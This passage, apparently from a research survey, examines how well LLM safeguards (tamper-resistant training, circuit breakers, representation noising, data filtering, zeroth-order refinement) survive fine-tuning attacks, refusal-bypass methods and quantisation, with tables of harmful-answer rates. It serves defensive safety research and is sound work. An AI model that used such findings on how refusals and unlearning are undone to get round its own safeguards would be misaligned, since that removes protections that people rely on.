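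*Latent adversarial training* also acts on internal vectors, but it trains the model to behave well despite a disturbance:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(\theta;\,h_k+\delta).$$

The experimenter looks for the change $\delta$ to layer $k$'s vector that does the most harm, then trains the model to give a safe answer despite that change. This is the SAM objective with the disturbance applied to the activations instead of the weights, so it is a regulariser in the same sense. It should help against later fine-tuning only to the extent that fine-tuning changes the vectors in ways the disturbances covered.

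### Rehearsing the attack in training

*Tamper-resistant training* aims at persistence directly. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeatedly simulated a fine-tuning attack during training and asked how the model would behave afterwards. For refusals, they used a preference loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\big(\theta+\Delta(\theta)\big)\Big]+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta),$$

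where $\Delta(\theta)$ is the change in the weights after up to 64 steps of training on harmful answers. The program computes the DPO gradient at the damaged weights and applies it to the undamaged ones. The second loss preserves general ability, partly by keeping the residual stream close to its original state on ordinary text. Training can change all the layers, but the preference loss acts only at the output.

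Training can lower this DPO loss by giving the model a larger preference margin to start with, so that more of it is left after the attack, or by moving the weights to a place where the same attack reduces the margin more slowly. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, although only the second would do more than train the ordinary preference for longer.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested several safeguards after five fine-tuning attacks, using harmful requests combined with methods for bypassing refusals. The conversation score is out of 10.

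| Safeguard | Conversation score before the attacks | Harmful answers after the attacks, average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 8.1 | 72.5 |
| Adversarial training on prompts | 6.0 | 78.3 |
| Representation noising | 6.2 | 74.5 |
| Circuit breakers | 8.0 | 84.8 |
| Tamper-resistant training | 6.3 | 63.9 |

Neither representation noising nor circuit breakers did better than ordinary refusal training. The comparison isn't entirely fair to noising, which was applied to an older Llama 2 model, while the other two methods used Llama 3 8B. Circuit breakers were not designed for attackers who change the weights, but their score clearly shows that a safeguard inside the network can work well against prompts and poorly against fine-tuning.

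Tamper-resistant training reduced harmful answers by less than nine points and made the model noticeably worse at conversation. So even a preference loss that simulates the attack during training made refusals only modestly more persistent.

The method worked better for removing knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues first trained a safeguard that maps the residual stream at every layer to random vectors when the text concerns a hazardous subject. They then trained the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, this time with a loss that keeps its predictions uncertain. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing would score 25 per cent.

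| Training | General knowledge (%) | Biosecurity before attacks (%) | Biosecurity after attacks, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Random vectors at every layer | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Rehearsed attacks | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Both | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

Changing every layer on its own did almost nothing to make unlearning last. Fine-tuning brought back most of the knowledge, nearly as easily as it did after other kinds of unlearning. Combining rehearsed attacks with changing every layer worked no better after fine-tuning than rehearsed attacks alone.

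The method works partly by making the model hard to fine-tune on the hazardous subject at all. When the protection held, the attacked models also did badly on general knowledge. Harmless fine-tuning on economics still worked, raising economics accuracy from 59.7 to 64.7 per cent while the biosecurity score rose only from 28.1 to 30.1.

The protection was consistent for 500 steps of fine-tuning, but at 1,000 steps it depended on the order of the attacker's training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues credit an independent durability study with finding this dependence, which they then confirmed. They traced the better results in their first release to a software fault that had limited testing to orders seen in training.

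Attackers may not need fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used well-known methods that don't involve it to raise attack success rates against protected models from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent (*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*). Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one phase of a model's life rarely work against attacks from another (*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*).

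### Disrupting an ability and adding a preference

Representation noising and circuit breakers mainly make harmful text harder to produce. A network trained with a preference loss has to keep enough information about both answers to compare them, and disrupting everything connected with harmful text could destroy some of that information. The model might also answer harmful requests with nonsense, which is safe but expresses no preference for refusing.

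Later fine-tuning should also need fewer examples to undo a preference than to rebuild an ability that is really missing, because it only has to reverse the order of two answers the model can already write. So even if the effects of successful noising persist well, those of an intermediate preference loss might not.

Rosati and colleagues' freezing test would be easy to adapt. One could train a model with DPO losses at every layer, freezing the bottom, middle or top layers in different runs and matching all the runs on their final margin. One would then fine-tune each model on the same harmful examples and count how many it took to remove the preference. If models with frozen lower layers lost the preference after fewer examples than those with frozen upper layers, layer depth would matter for preferences as well as for abilities.

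### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can also filter a dangerous subject out of the pretraining data, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) does, to protect an open model against tampering. This safeguard affects every layer without applying a loss to the intermediate ones, because the network never learned the material.

Filtering avoids the main weakness of ordinary refusal training, which is that harmful fine-tuning mostly reactivates what the model already knows. In support of this, Rosati and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful answers did not make harmfulness any easier for their probes to detect. If the knowledge has been filtered out, an attacker has to supply it. But this protection is limited, because enough examples can teach even the network with random weights to imitate harmful answers.

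Filtering training data works better for facts than for preferences. A developer can leave out specialised texts on dangerous pathogens and still have a useful model. But a model's willingness to comply with requests comes from training it to be helpful, and no filter could remove that willingness without making the model much less useful. Filtering also can't teach a model which of two answers to prefer, and removing too much text about harm might make that harder to learn.

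### Robustness from the optimiser

Some robustness requires no change to the content of the training at all. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, kept the same safety data and loss but changed how the last few training steps estimate the gradient. Their *zeroth-order* method measures the loss $f$ after a small random change to the weights and again after the opposite change:

$$g=\frac{f(\theta+\beta v)-f(\theta-\beta v)}{2\beta}\,v.$$

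Here $v$ is a random direction and $\beta$ sets the size of the change. On average, such steps reduce the loss over a neighbourhood of the current weights. Suppose the loss is 0.1 at one setting of the weights but jumps to 2.1 after a small change, while at another setting it is 0.2 and rises only to 0.4. The first setting is better under the ordinary training loss, but the second will usually be better under the averaged loss. SAM is designed to find flat regions for the same reason.

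Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B 100 ordinary steps of safety training and then refined it with the new method. They tested how well its refusals survived *quantisation*, which stores numbers with fewer digits to save memory. With both weights and activations stored in 4 bits, the refinement reduced the rate of harmful answers from 14.7 to 12.3 per cent by one measure and from 25.0 to 17.7 per cent by another. Without quantisation, the refinement made almost no difference.

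Ten more steps of ordinary training helped less than ten zeroth-order steps, so the gain doesn't come just from training for longer. This supports the regularisation reading, because neither the preference nor the position of the loss changed. But the improvements were small, and with random noise in the weights one measure got slightly worse. Liu and colleagues did not test further fine-tuning, so their results are more about accidental disturbances than about whether safety persists through later training. The unlearning experiments with SAM are closer to testing this, and in them smoothing slowed relearning.

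The choice of layers had no consistent effect. Liu and colleagues also tried refining only the layers that weakened safety most when disturbed. With 4-bit weights and activations, this gave fewer harmful answers on all three measures than refining the whole network did. With 4-bit weights alone, refining the whole network gave fewer on all three.
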